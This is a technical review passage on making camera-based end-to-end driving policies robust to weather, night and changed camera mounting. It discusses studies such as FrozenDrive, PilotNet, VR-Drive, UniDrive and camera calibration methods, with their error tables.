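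Two recent studies measure how generated images affect planned paths. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FrozenDrive*, trained the planner SparseDrive on nuScenes recordings from normal conditions and tested it on real night and rain recordings. In other versions of the training data, they replaced some of the images with night or rain versions, which *FrozenDrive* generates from labels and a text description. It leaves the weights of a general image generator unchanged so that the generator keeps what it learned about night and weather from other pictures.

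| Images used in training | L2 error at night | L2 error in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions only | 1.40 m | 0.75 m |
| With hand-made night or rain filters | 1.24 m | 0.76 m |
| With *FrozenDrive* images | 0.93 m | 0.58 m |

Generated images helped both at night and in rain, while filters helped only at night. Two other image generators had results between those of the filters and *FrozenDrive*. The filters' weaker results don't contradict the success of crude alterations on the real car, because Jeong and colleagues used one filter method for each condition instead of a varied mixture. They did not compare training on generated images with training on real night or rain recordings, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of real recordings the generated images provide.

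In *Drive&Gen*, a generator recreated recorded scenes in different weather and at different times of day. The planner, a vision-language model, had an average error over five seconds of 0.858 metres without rain and 0.874 with it, and of 0.865 at noon and 0.876 at midnight. But replacing real videos with generated ones under the same conditions raised the error from 0.755 to 0.859 metres, more than six times the effect of rain. The videos were only 128 by 128 pixels, and the model also received the car's past positions and speeds, so the small effect of weather is weak evidence of how well the planner could see.

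*Drive&Gen* also fine-tuned the planner on a million generated videos and then on real ones. This reduced the error on real recordings by 1.2 percent in rain and 3.1 percent at night, compared with fine-tuning on real videos alone. The generated videos kept the original weather and time of day, so the gain didn't come from a larger share of rain or darkness in the training data.

Researchers can also use edited images for testing. *CLAP* (2026) edits recorded scenes to show rain and dusk, with the same conditions in every camera view, and reuses the recorded vehicle positions. As in the other two studies, the planner does not control a car. The crude alterations therefore have the strongest evidence from actual driving, although the more realistic methods may prove better in road tests.

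### Earlier trials in low sun, at night and on snow

An older study, *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), tested smaller camera-based networks on a real car in three trials at different times of day. The training data came from about two hours of real driving in varied weather and light, extended with new views from the VISTA simulator. Most interventions still happened between about 3 and 4 pm, when the sun was most likely to shine straight into the camera. The policies failed most often at a sharp bend where snow beside the road added reflections. In strong sunlight, the steering also switched rapidly back and forth.

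Their method adds a final control step to the network. The network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error, and a function $V$ combines these values and their rates of change into one measure of deviation. The control step then looks for steering that satisfies

$$\dot V+\varepsilon V\le 0$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes and $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant. This makes the deviation shrink at least exponentially. The policy needed fewer interventions than a plain network, but the guarantee applies to the estimated position, which glare can make wrong.

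To limit the effect of poor estimates, the group also had the network estimate its own uncertainty. The method calculates steering for a range of possible positions and chooses the most strongly supported command. This reduced the average deviation from 1.29 to 0.84 metres in the trials with the most sunlight. However, it could not recover visual information lost to sunlight, and 0.84 metres is still a large error in an ordinary lane.

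In 2022, Tampuu and colleagues compared cameras with lidar on Estonian rally roads. Their lidar networks worked fairly well in the dark. One drove 1,027 metres per intervention on its first night test and 2,792 on its second, against 4,233 by day. The camera networks steered off the road immediately at night and on snow.

A software mistake had swapped the red and blue channels in those camera tests. The three main camera networks still averaged 665 to 744 metres per intervention with the same mistake in autumn daylight, so the swap can't be the whole explanation. The camera tests without the mistake took place in spring and the main lidar tests in autumn and winter, so the daytime results are a poor basis for ranking the sensors.

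Lidar's advantage at night seems to come mainly from supplying its own light. A network that received only the strength of the reflected laser light drove 4,223 metres per intervention by day, compared with 76 metres for one that received only distances. On snow, which reflects light differently from bare ground and plants, even the full lidar networks needed far more interventions. They drove reasonably well in the forest but failed to stay on the road between open fields.

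### Combining several kinds of sensor

Rain and fog also scatter lidar light. On the 450-metre street, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a second driving system, a conventional modular one that detects obstacles with lidar. It failed at all three strengths of their simplified rain and fog simulations. More detailed simulations were too slow to run on the car. In the offline test, the simplified ones disturbed obstacle detection more than the detailed ones did, so real weather may be less harmful.

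Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, combines cameras, lidar and radar. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale, and that radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heating and automatic cleaning for the sensors, which could remove mud or water before it affects the images. The driving system also distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and slows the car when it detects poor grip.

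Waymo's record doesn't settle whether a camera-only imitation policy could drive safely in bad weather. Its cars also use detailed maps, which help when visibility is poor, and a separate system that checks every planned path. The total distance driven can't show how much each contributes.

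## Training on more camera positions

Training on altered images, even crudely altered ones, helped a network cope with mud and glare on a familiar street. Similarly, when a network trains on views of the road from several camera positions, a rule that fits only one mounting no longer gives the lowest loss. But choosing the training target takes more care here, because the same view can require two different actions.

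### Drift and remounting

Suppose a car is driving in the centre of a straight lane with its camera half a metre further to the right than in training. If no part of the car is visible, the image is the same as a normally mounted camera would record after the car had drifted half a metre to the right. The drifted car should steer left, but the car with the moved camera should drive straight on because it is still in the lane centre.

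Anyone who adds displaced views to the training data therefore has to decide whether each view represents a drifted car or a remounted camera. A drifted car needs a new target that steers it back, while the recorded target remains correct for a remounted camera. A network that receives only the image can't learn both targets for sideways shifts. If both targets appear equally often for the same image, a squared-error loss is lowest when the network outputs their average, which is half the correction that a drifted car needs and an unwanted turn for a centred one. Yaw causes the same conflict.

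The recorded target still applies when the camera's height or pitch changes. A car can't drift upwards, so a view from a metre higher must come from a different mounting. For a tilted view, the target applies whether a bracket or the suspension caused the tilt. It is also nearly right for a forward shift, since a car one metre further along its lane needs almost the same steering.

### NVIDIA's side cameras

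The best-known use of displaced camera views is to teach a policy to correct drift. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained NVIDIA's PilotNet on recordings from three cameras behind the windscreen. The finished network steered using only the centre camera. The left and right cameras showed what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been too far to one side. The group simulated other shifts, and all rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera. They chose the size of each change at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human driving.

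Each displaced image had a steering target that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 30 metres in that time. A single arc that removes a half-metre offset over this distance has a radius of 900 metres, so the correction is gentle. For a remounted camera on the same straight road, the target would be to steer straight.

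This method does not directly protect against remounting the camera, and it is counterproductive when the camera moves sideways. If a camera is mounted 10 centimetres too far to the right, a network trained this way steers to centre the camera in the lane, which leaves the car 10 centimetres left of centre. This is consistent with the comma four's warning about off-centre mounts. The shifts and rotations were all horizontal, so they gave the network no examples of a higher, lower or tilted camera.

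Training on one kind of camera displacement may not prepare a policy for another. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early trial in which a small robot followed a cycle path. After training with shifted views only, the robot drifted off the path within a few tens of metres. The group suspected that it had learned to recover from a wrong position but not from a wrong direction. Adding rotated views with matching corrections solved the problem.

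The group did not rely on the side cameras to make PilotNet work on different cars. In 2016 its two recording cars, a Lincoln and a Ford Focus, had cameras in similar positions. By 2020 it warped each image to a standard camera position in a separate step before the network received it.

### A network that learned the warp

The warp that produced the displaced views treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, so poles, cars and buildings come out distorted. In 2019 these distortions turned out to be a big problem for training, although the group had thought in 2016 that they were not.

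PilotNet's developers tested new versions in a simulator that replayed real recordings and warped each image to match the position of the simulated car. In mid-2019, scores in this simulator kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. Networks trained only to stay in lane also made perfect lane changes when the recording contained one. They had learned to steer towards the position where the distortion from warping disappeared, which was the human driver's recorded path, but this distortion doesn't exist on a real road.

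To measure the effect, the group recorded the same motorway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right edge. A network that looks at the road should drive in the same place in both replays. With $y_L$ and $y_R$ as the network's average offsets from the lane centre in the two replays, $\bar y$ as their mean, and $h_L$ and $h_R$ as the human driver's offsets, the score is

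$$\frac12\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{h_R}\right|\times100\%$$

If the human driver is one metre off-centre on each side and the network follows by half a metre each time, the score is 50 percent. Networks trained to return to the human path often scored above 50 percent. When the target was the lane centre instead, scores fell below 5 percent and the cars drove well on the road. Human drivers typically wander by about 20 centimetres, so with the new target some undistorted images needed a correction and some distorted ones did not, and the network could no longer use distortion to tell whether a correction was needed.

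In training for remounted cameras, the target does not change with the camera position, so the distortion can't reveal the target in the same way. But a network could still learn to recognise artificial views by their flaws and handle them differently from real ones. It might then fail when a camera has really been moved. The depth network of Koledić and colleagues did something similar when it learned to recognise real images and ignore their camera values.

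### How VR-Drive trains on rendered mountings

VR-Drive, the planner that Cho and colleagues built along with their viewpoint benchmark, trains on views of the second kind, in which the camera has moved and the car has not. It renders them from a 3D model of the scene instead of assuming flat ground. All the real images come from one rig. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. An image encoder extracts features from the camera images, and the network estimates a depth for every pixel.
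2. The network turns the pixels into 3D Gaussians, which are soft coloured blobs. The depth determines a blob's position, and further layers predict its size, orientation, opacity and colour.
3. The software draws a new camera height, pitch and forward position at random and renders the blobs from there.
4. The planner receives either the original images or the rendered ones, chosen at random. The recorded path remains the target.
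5. A memory supplies features of objects detected in earlier frames, which may have come from other camera positions. The planner combines them with the current features, so it has to represent an object in a way that works across views.
6. If the planner received rendered images, an extra loss pulls their features towards those of the original images.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one set of outputs serves as the training target for another. For each detected object $i$, the network chooses points around the object's 3D box, finds them in the images and adds up the image features there with learned weights. This gives $S_i$ for the original view and $\tilde S_i$ for the rendered one. The loss is

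$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I^*|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I^*}\big\lVert\tilde S_i-\operatorname{stopgrad}(S_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal I^*$ contains only objects detected with high confidence, which keeps background and doubtful boxes out. The "stopgrad" operation treats the original features as fixed for this loss. Without it, the network could also reduce the difference by making the good features more like the poor ones.

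No real photograph exists from the new camera position, so the renderer is checked indirectly during training. One check compares rendered views at neighbouring moments with the real images from those moments. The other reconstructs the original view from the rendered one and compares it with the original image.

The distillation loss can cause problems when a lower camera does not see everything that the original one saw. If a van hides a car in the rendered view, the loss still trains the network to reproduce the features of that car. This could lead the network to predict objects without visual evidence. Cho and colleagues illustrate one example with the camera lowered, in which VR-Drive correctly does not detect the hidden cars. They do not measure how often it detects objects that are not there.

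### VR-Drive's scores

VR-Drive performs much more evenly across camera positions than the planners trained without such views:

| Camera change | L2 error | Collision rate | CARLA driving score | CARLA route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 m | 0.06% | 84.04 | 99.04 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.60 m | 0.06% | 75.00 | 100 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.70 m | 0.11% | 91.26 | 98.76 |
| Raised 1.0 m | 0.69 m | 0.11% | 98.44 | 98.99 |
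| Lowered 0.7 m | 0.69 m | 0.14% | 80.67 | 97.32 |
| Forward 1.0 m | 0.72 m | 0.13% | 95.88 | 96.35 |
| Average of the five changes | 0.68 m | 0.11% | 88.25 | 98.28 |

On the recorded scenes, moving the cameras adds 8 centimetres to the planner's average L2 error, compared with 28 centimetres for the same planner without the new measures. The collision rate nearly doubles, but only from about four colliding paths to about seven.

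Cho and colleagues also tested partial versions of the planner. Four of them show where the improvement comes from. Each cell gives the L2 error and then the collision rate:

| Version | Original cameras | Moved cameras, average |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new measures | 0.63 m, 0.14% | 0.91 m, 0.30% |
| Learns 3D reconstruction, planner never receives rendered views | 0.59 m, 0.07% | 0.90 m, 0.26% |
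| Planner also trains on rendered views | 0.63 m, 0.10% | 0.79 m, 0.19% |
| Full VR-Drive | 0.60 m, 0.06% | 0.68 m, 0.11% |

Learning to reconstruct the scene in 3D improves planning with the original cameras but barely changes the L2 error with moved ones. Better modelling of geometry is evidently not enough if all the planner's inputs still come from one rig. Feeding the planner rendered views cuts the error on moved cameras by 11 centimetres. The memory, the distillation loss and the check that reconstructs the original view together cut it by another 11 centimetres.

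Cho and colleagues say that improving the planner on new views does not make it worse on the original one. That is true when the full planner is compared with the version that has none of the measures. But from the second row to the third, the L2 error with the original cameras rose from 0.59 to 0.63 metres, so rendered views alone may slightly increase that error, and the other measures may offset the increase.

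Training on rendered views gives the planner both new images and new position values. Hashimoto and colleagues traced most of their planner's error under a forward shift to unfamiliar position values, so VR-Drive may owe part of its success to the new position values rather than the new images. Nobody has separated the two effects. A simple way to do so would be to train a planner on the original images with slightly altered position values and see how much of the improvement remains.

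VR-Drive still depends on accurate calibration of its cameras' positions, which Cho and colleagues list as a limitation and leave to future work.

### Does it generalise to new positions?

The paper calls the five test positions "unseen" because the training data had no real images from them, but the rendered training images did cover them. VR-Drive trained on renders with random pitches from −10 to 5 degrees, heights from 0.7 metres below to 1.0 metre above the original, and forward shifts from −0.2 to 1.0 metres. Every test value is an endpoint of one of these ranges. The main result therefore shows that a planner can learn to handle camera positions that its developers anticipated.

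Two further versions used other ranges:

| Training range | Pitch | Height | Forward shift | L2 error, moved cameras | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | −10° to 5° | −0.7 to 1.0 m | −0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.68 m | 0.11% |
| Wider | −15° to 10° | −1.0 to 1.5 m | −0.5 to 1.5 m | 0.68 m | 0.12% |
| Narrower | −5° to 2° | −0.3 to 0.5 m | −0.1 to 0.5 m | 0.82 m | 0.13% |

The narrower training range is the strongest test of generalisation, because every test displacement is at least twice as large as the largest training displacement in the same direction. Cho and colleagues describe performance as consistent across the three versions. This is fair for collisions, since 0.13 percent is close to 0.11 and far below the 0.30 percent of the planner without the new measures. The L2 error of 0.82 metres is less encouraging, because it preserves only about two-fifths of the main version's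 improvement. The paths were safer than those of the planner without the new measures, but often still far from the recorded ones.

The wider range did almost no harm, with the same L2 error of 0.60 metres on the original cameras. This may matter more to a carmaker than generalisation in the strict sense, because it knows roughly where the cameras of its next few models will go and can choose a range that includes them. All three ranges also include tilts of a degree or two and height changes of a few centimetres, though the benchmark does not test changes that small. None includes yaw, roll, sideways shifts or a different lens.

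VR-Drive's results look even better in CARLA, where it averaged 88.25 with moved cameras and 84.04 with the cameras in their training positions. A higher or more forward camera may simply capture more of the scene, although Stelzer and colleagues found that raising the camera did not automatically improve driving. Chance is the more likely explanation. If camera position made no difference to VR-Drive, the spread of its six scores would imply a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single score. The difference between one score and the average of the other five would then have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the observed difference is 4. The hardest positions also differ between the two tests. A forward shift gives the largest L2 error on the recorded scenes but one of the best driving scores in CARLA, while a 5-degree tilt does no harm on the recorded scenes but gives the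 worst score in CARLA.

Noise of this size can't explain VR-Drive's advantage over the baseline, which averaged 48.25 with moved cameras. VR-Drive's average penalty multiplier was about 0.90, the same as a policy would get for hitting one car every four routes. The baseline's was about 0.51, which is worse than hitting one car on every route. CARLA renders the view from a moved camera directly, without the flaws of a reconstruction. A network that had only learned to recognise flawed images would have gained little in CARLA, so this comparison is the best evidence that VR-Drive learned something about camera position itself.

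### Recording with many real rigs

Real recordings from differently mounted cameras would avoid rendering flaws. They would also include details that a rendering can easily omit, such as a new car's bonnet, windscreen and lenses. In simulation, training on mixed sensor positions recovered much of the infraction score that Stelzer and colleagues' policies had lost.

The main objection is that the training data is hard to obtain. Cho and colleagues call the approach impractical because nobody can record from every possible camera position in advance, and because their kind of planner also needs labelled objects and maps. NVIDIA notes in a guide to its scene-reconstruction software NuRec that a carmaker may need the data before the new vehicle exists.

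Datasets recorded with different camera rigs usually differ in other ways too. One may come from a tall car in Singapore and another from a low car in Germany. A network can then recognise the dataset from its colours, lens or streets and learn a separate fixed rule for each, without learning to judge camera height from the image. It would do well on both cars but might still fail on a third. Stelzer and colleagues avoided this in CARLA by recording all their sensor positions in the same run. A real car could do the same with a few cameras mounted at different heights, so that each drive would provide several views with the same correct path. This would resemble NVIDIA's use of side cameras, except that the targets would not need adjusting.

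A recent policy trained on several datasets shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about mounting from such mixtures. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a network with 68 million parameters that drives with a single front camera. Its training data come from three sources:

| Source | Approximate hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset | 1,650 | 93% |
| nuPlan, the part with camera images | 124 | 7% |
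| Reconstructed scenes for the AlpaSim simulator | 7 | 0.4% |

The policy receives the current front image, the front image from one second earlier, the car's speed and sometimes points along the intended route. It does not receive the camera's height, pitch or focal length, so unless an earlier step converts the images to a common format, the network must infer any difference in mounting from the images themselves.

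The training could encourage it to do so. In the first stage, the network learns to locate objects and draw a top-down map, and it would do this badly with a single rule for converting image row to distance if the cameras differ enough. But 93 percent of the hours come from one source, so a rule that suits that source would already give a low average loss. The dataset varies mostly in geography. According to NVIDIA, it covers 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, which helps with unfamiliar streets, but the network can't learn about camera height from this variety if the cars all carry the camera in the same place.

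KE:SAI trains the policy in three stages to prevent two other shortcuts, steering towards the route points and continuing at the current speed. The policy first receives the car's speed in the second stage and the route points in the third. A rule that relies on a fixed camera position is the same type of shortcut, but withholding inputs can't prevent it because the rule needs only the image.

With one set of weights, the policy roughly matches the best comparable policies on six benchmarks. This is an advance over separately tuned networks, and it suggests that the policy copes with whatever differences exist between the benchmarks' cameras. A benchmark with a camera position absent from training, but with similar roads and traffic, would better test the effect of camera position.

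### What rendering costs and where it fails

VR-Drive's renderer is fast because it predicts the whole 3D scene in one pass. The method used for the viewpoint benchmark is slower because it fits each sequence separately. On a single graphics card of the type Cho and colleagues used, it would need at least 230 days for the 700 training sequences of nuScenes. However, it renders higher-quality images because it can combine evidence from the whole sequence.

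NuRec also builds a model of each scene in advance, but developers can reuse it for any number of camera rigs. NVIDIA has published more than 1,500 such scenes of about 20 seconds each. They total about eight hours of driving, far less than KE:SAI's 1,800 hours of recordings.

A renderer can't show parts of a scene that the original cameras never recorded. NVIDIA warns that quality may drop when the new camera is far from the recorded route or points at areas the original cameras barely covered. Its clean-up network, Harmonizer, removes visible flaws but can't recover missing parts of the scene or correct a wrong calibration. The missing parts hardly matter for a small tilt, but for a camera a metre higher they include road surfaces behind other cars, which a policy may need when it decides whether to pull out.

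A generator trained on street images can fill such gaps with plausible content. *DriveCamSim* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that produces camera images from object positions, a road map, earlier images and the desired camera parameters. It links pixels in different images through their positions in 3D space, so that it would not depend on one camera rig. When the group turned the front camera 20 degrees to the left, both the cars and the background moved correctly, whereas an older generator produced nearly the same picture as before the turn.

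Large shifts and large rotations about two of the three axes still gave poor images. If the axes follow the usual camera convention, those rotations are pitch and roll. A training set made this way would be least reliable for large tilts, where a policy is most likely to need new examples.

Even small changes to the camera parameters made planning worse. Sun and colleagues generated the nuScenes test images with the original camera parameters and again with slightly altered ones, then ran SparseDrive on both sets. Its object detection accuracy fell only from 19.6 to 19.1, but its L2 error rose from 0.69 to 0.98 metres and its collision rate from 0.19 to 0.42 percent. The altered parameters imitated the random resizing, cropping and rotation already applied to SparseDrive's training images.

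Poor images could explain the rise, but two weaker versions of the generator produced similar increases of 0.24 and 0.31 metres. Either all versions share a flaw that affects planning, or SparseDrive's planning is sensitive to small camera changes that barely affect its object detection. In the second case, a detector's performance on rendered images would be an unreliable way to judge their value for training a planner. NVIDIA used object detection to test NuRec in an internal project, where training on rendered views for a new vehicle improved detection compared with a model that had no data for that vehicle. The published result does not cover planning or driving.

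## Correcting the image or telling the network where the camera is

Recording or rendering enough new camera views takes a lot of data and computing. Measuring where the new camera is and using that measurement while the car drives may take less of both. Software can alter the new camera's image to look like one from the training camera, so the network needs no change. This works almost perfectly for a tilt but only roughly for a change of height. Software can instead give the network the camera's position and angles and rely on the network to allow for them, but this can fail badly if the network has trained with only one camera rig.

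### Rotating the image back

To undo a tilt, software builds the expected image pixel by pixel. For each pixel $q$ that the training camera would have recorded, it looks up a pixel $q'$ in the new camera's image:

$$q'\sim K_{\text{new}}\,R\,K_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,q$$

Read from right to left, the formula turns the pixel into a viewing direction, rotates that direction from the training camera's orientation to the new one, and finds where the new lens records it. The distance to the object does not matter, because the camera has turned without moving. In the earlier example of a camera tilted one degree down, the road point 30 metres away appears 33 pixels below the centre of the image, and the software moves it to 50 pixels below, where the training camera would have recorded it.

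The two intrinsic matrices can differ, so the same formula also corrects for a different lens. *BADAS-3.0* (2026), which presents a single-camera driving model, uses a simple version of this correction. Its training cameras had focal lengths of 0.48 to 0.60 times the image width. The front camera in the Waymo dataset has a much narrower view, with a focal length of 1.08 times the image width. Resizing the Waymo image to fill the network's input would make everything look nearly twice as large as it should. The software instead places the image on a black canvas 1.8 times as wide, so that the focal length is 0.60 times the canvas width. On Waymo and two other datasets with narrow front cameras, the model had lower errors with this framing than with plain resizing.

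In a second step, *BADAS-3.0* fits one scale factor for each output, using ten short labelled recordings from the new camera. On a flat road, changing the camera height multiplies every inferred distance by the same factor, so these scale factors could in principle also correct part of that error.

A garage can also correct the camera itself. Tesla (2023) has technicians use a special wrench to adjust a forward camera that is outside its pitch range. Each full turn of the wrench tilts the camera by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Unlike warping the image, this keeps all of the intended view, but the technician has to remove the rear-view mirror first.

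### How a moving car measures its camera angles

The warp needs the rotation $R$, and a car can estimate most of it from its own motion. When the car drives straight ahead, everything stationary in the image seems to spread out from one point, which marks the direction of travel. If the camera points exactly forward, this point is the image centre. If it lies $v_0$ pixels above the centre and $u_0$ pixels to the right, the camera points down and to the left by approximately

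$$\text{pitch}=\arctan(v_0/f),\qquad \text{yaw}=\arctan(u_0/f)$$

comma.ai, which makes the comma four and the openpilot software that runs on it, turned this problem into a public programming contest. The contest description, *calib challenge*, says that the devices are not mounted perfectly and that pitch and yaw vary between installations. It calls estimating these angles "essential for accurate control of the vehicle". Contestants receive one-minute driving videos and predict both angles for every frame. The description recommends starting from the direction of motion in the image. At the contest's focal length of about 910 pixels, an error of one degree moves the point marking that direction by 16 pixels.

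The contest ignores frames in which the car is moving slower than 4 metres per second, presumably because the image changes too little between frames to give a reliable direction. Turning also causes problems because the camera rotates as it moves. A test file for openpilot's calibration code, reposted by the software company Qodo, therefore runs the code with different speeds and turning rates.

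The car travels parallel to the road even when a heavy load tilts its body, so the method measures the camera's pitch relative to the road, which is the angle that matters for judging distance. A warp based on an estimate averaged over several minutes would correct for a crooked mount or a full boot, but not for the brief dip of the nose under braking.

The direction of travel isn't enough to work out the camera's roll or height. When the car drives straight ahead, the point it is moving toward stays at the same place in the image even if the camera is rolled around that direction or mounted higher or lower. To find the height, the software needs a known length, such as the distance the car has travelled, measured at its wheels. NVIDIA's calibration software estimates roll, pitch, yaw and height. It finds pitch and yaw together by comparing the camera's apparent direction of movement with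 the car's measured motion. NVIDIA considers it unrealistic to get the accuracy that lane-holding needs from factory calibration alone.

Other systems do not estimate height. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2023) calibrate cameras and three other kinds of sensor by estimating only the three angles, which they consider especially important for automated braking and lane keeping. Mapbox's *Dynamic camera calibration* describes software for placing road features on a map. The software finds the angles from the point where parallel lines appear to meet, and assumes a height of 1.3 metres unless the app supplies another value. If the camera is at 1.5 metres, flat-road distances come out 13 percent too short. For a slightly misplaced mount, a height error matters less than a pitch error, but it becomes serious when the device is moved from a saloon to a van.

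### Virtual cameras

If the camera has moved as well as turned, correcting the image requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows. In *UniDrive*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume these distances. They define a set of virtual cameras and convert every car's images to those views before passing them to an object detector. The detector also trains on converted images, so it always works with the same virtual cameras.

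For a virtual pixel $v$ rows below the image centre, the method begins by assuming that it shows flat road. With the virtual camera at height $h$, the road at that row lies at a depth of

$$Z=\frac{f\,h}{v}$$

If the resulting point is farther than a threshold $D_0$, the method places it on a curved surface at that distance instead. It then calculates where the real cameras would see the point and copies the pixel from there, blending the images if several cameras cover it. When the real and virtual cameras are in the same place, the depth cancels out and only the rotation warp remains.

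The assumption holds for the road but not for anything standing on it. Suppose the virtual camera is at 1.6 metres, the real one is at 2.5 metres, and $D_0$ is 50 metres. A van 10 metres ahead has a window edge 1.6 metres above the road. In the virtual view, the edge should be level with the image centre and the bottom of the tyres 160 pixels lower. The conversion puts the tyres in the right place but the edge 58 pixels too low, which makes the lower part of the van look about a third shorter than it is. With a virtual camera at 1.5 metres and a real one only 10 centimetres higher, it would look about 5 percent shorter. Virtual cameras therefore work much better for small changes of height than for large ones, and they distort objects more than lane markings.

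Even so, the converted images helped the detector in CARLA. Li and colleagues trained a camera-based version of the detector BEVFusion at a camera height of 1.6 metres and tested it at 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 metres. Its accuracy fell by more than 10 percent without the conversion and by 3.0 percent with it. The test measured object detection in simulated images, and a driving policy's performance could fall by more or less, depending on which objects it misplaces and whether they affect its path.

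In the main experiments, the rigs also differed in the number of cameras, their lenses and their placement. The scores below are mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100. A detector trained on a rig like that of nuScenes, with five 70-degree cameras and one 110-degree camera, scored 63.9 on its own rig. Of seven other rigs, it scored 67.5 on one with six 70-degree cameras and below 10 on the other six. With virtual cameras, it scored between 58.9 and 69.4 on all seven.

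Most of this improvement seems to come from correcting the lenses. Two of the rigs had the same six 80-degree cameras in different places, and switching between them lowered the unmodified detector's score by only 3.4 or 5.9 points. On the rig it had not trained on, it scored 63.3 in one direction and 63.2 in the other, compared with 66.2 and 64.5 with virtual cameras. Converting images to virtual cameras can also reduce accuracy on the original rig. On one of these two rigs, it lowered the score of a detector trained and tested on that rig from 69.1 to 63.1.

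The position of the virtual cameras also matters. When Li and colleagues placed them all at the centre of the roof, the detector did well on some rigs and poorly on others. They got more even results by searching for positions that kept the total misplacement of labelled objects low across all the rigs. A carmaker with a known range of vehicles could do this, but a new vehicle outside that range might need a new search and a retrained detector.

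### Converting old recordings for a new car

Developers can make old recordings look as if the new car had made them, instead of making the new car's images look like the old ones. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, tested this for a change from an SUV to a subcompact car. They built the CamShift dataset in CARLA, where both camera rigs recorded the same scenes at the same time. The subcompact's cameras were 50 centimetres lower than the SUV's. Its front and rear cameras were 90 centimetres closer together, and its left and right cameras were 20 centimetres closer. Both rigs used the same lenses.

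For each SUV recording, the group trained a neural radiance field, a network that represents a scene in 3D, and used it to render the images that the subcompact's cameras would have recorded. They then retrained the detectors on these images. The conversion happens before the detectors are trained, so the finished car needs no extra processing. Training each radiance field took about 1.5 hours, so the 700 training scenes would take roughly 43 days if processed one at a time on a single machine.

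All the scores in this table come from tests on the subcompact's original images:

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer, single frame | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

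On average, conversion recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. It also reduced the extra error in the detected objects' positions from 0.34 to 0.09 metres. Position error may matter more for planning than the number of objects found.

BEVDet gained almost nothing, apparently because small differences between rendered and original images were enough to lower its score. Embacher and colleagues also rendered the SUV scenes from their original viewpoint, trained the detectors on the result and tested them on the original images. With no change of camera, BEVDet fell from 44.2 to 24.6, while the other detectors lost only 4 to 6 points. Even a perfectly placed virtual camera might therefore not have helped BEVDet. A developer could run the same check on a driving policy before converting a whole dataset.

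### Giving the planner 3D positions

Hashimoto and colleagues extend the World4Drive planner with geometric information from Depth Anything 3, a large network pretrained to estimate depth and 3D structure from images. They don't alter the new images or the training recordings. They keep Depth Anything 3's weights fixed while the planner trains, so that training on driving recordings from one rig can't overwrite what the network has learned.

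The planner uses this network in two ways. The simpler one labels each pixel with a position in the space around the car. For a pixel at image position $(u,v)$ with estimated depth $D$,

$$\mathbf p=R\big(K^{-1}[u,v,1]^{\top}D\big)+\mathbf d$$

where $K$ contains the camera's intrinsics, $R$ is its orientation and $\mathbf d$ its position on the car. The planner converts $\mathbf p$ into a list of sine and cosine values, passes them through a small network and adds the result to the image features. In principle, a lane marking 10 metres ahead of the car then has the same label whichever camera records it.

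The planner also receives Depth Anything 3's internal features, which contain information about the scene's geometry that a single depth value per pixel would lose. The planner computes a weighted mixture of these features for each of its own image features, with weights that it learns.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the two additions separately. The table gives L2 errors in metres, on the same re-rendered nuScenes scenes as before:

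| Camera change | World4Drive | With new depth estimates only | With internal features only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Raised 1.0 m | 1.06 | 4.58 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Lowered 0.7 m | 5.01 | 5.27 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Forward 1.0 m | 7.10 | 7.91 | 4.94 | 6.61 |

With the cameras lowered by 0.7 metres, the full planner has an L2 error of 0.90 metres instead of 5.01 and a collision rate of 0.46 percent instead of 5.44. The improvement comes from the internal features, since the new depth estimates alone slightly increase the error. Better depth is evidently not enough if the planner still processes the position labels as it did for the camera rig it was trained on.

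The full planner has slightly smaller L2 errors than VR-Drive for both tilts and the raised cameras. However, VR-Drive has lower collision rates in all five cases and performs far better with the forward shift, where the full planner's L2 error is still 6.61 metres.

### Why the correct position made planning worse

After the forward shift, the formula adds one metre to the forward position of every pixel at a given depth. These labels are correct, but the planner has never trained with them. When Hashimoto and colleagues calculated the labels from the old camera positions instead, the L2 error fell to 0.51 metres and the collision rate fell from 5.21 to 0.29 percent.

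The camera position $\mathbf d$ never changed during training, so the planner never had to learn that a pixel's label and its place in the image can vary independently, and could rely on their usual combination. The sine and cosine values may increase the error. A wave that repeats every two metres changes sign after one metre, so a small change of position can produce an input very different from the training data. Nobody has tested whether this explains the size of the error.

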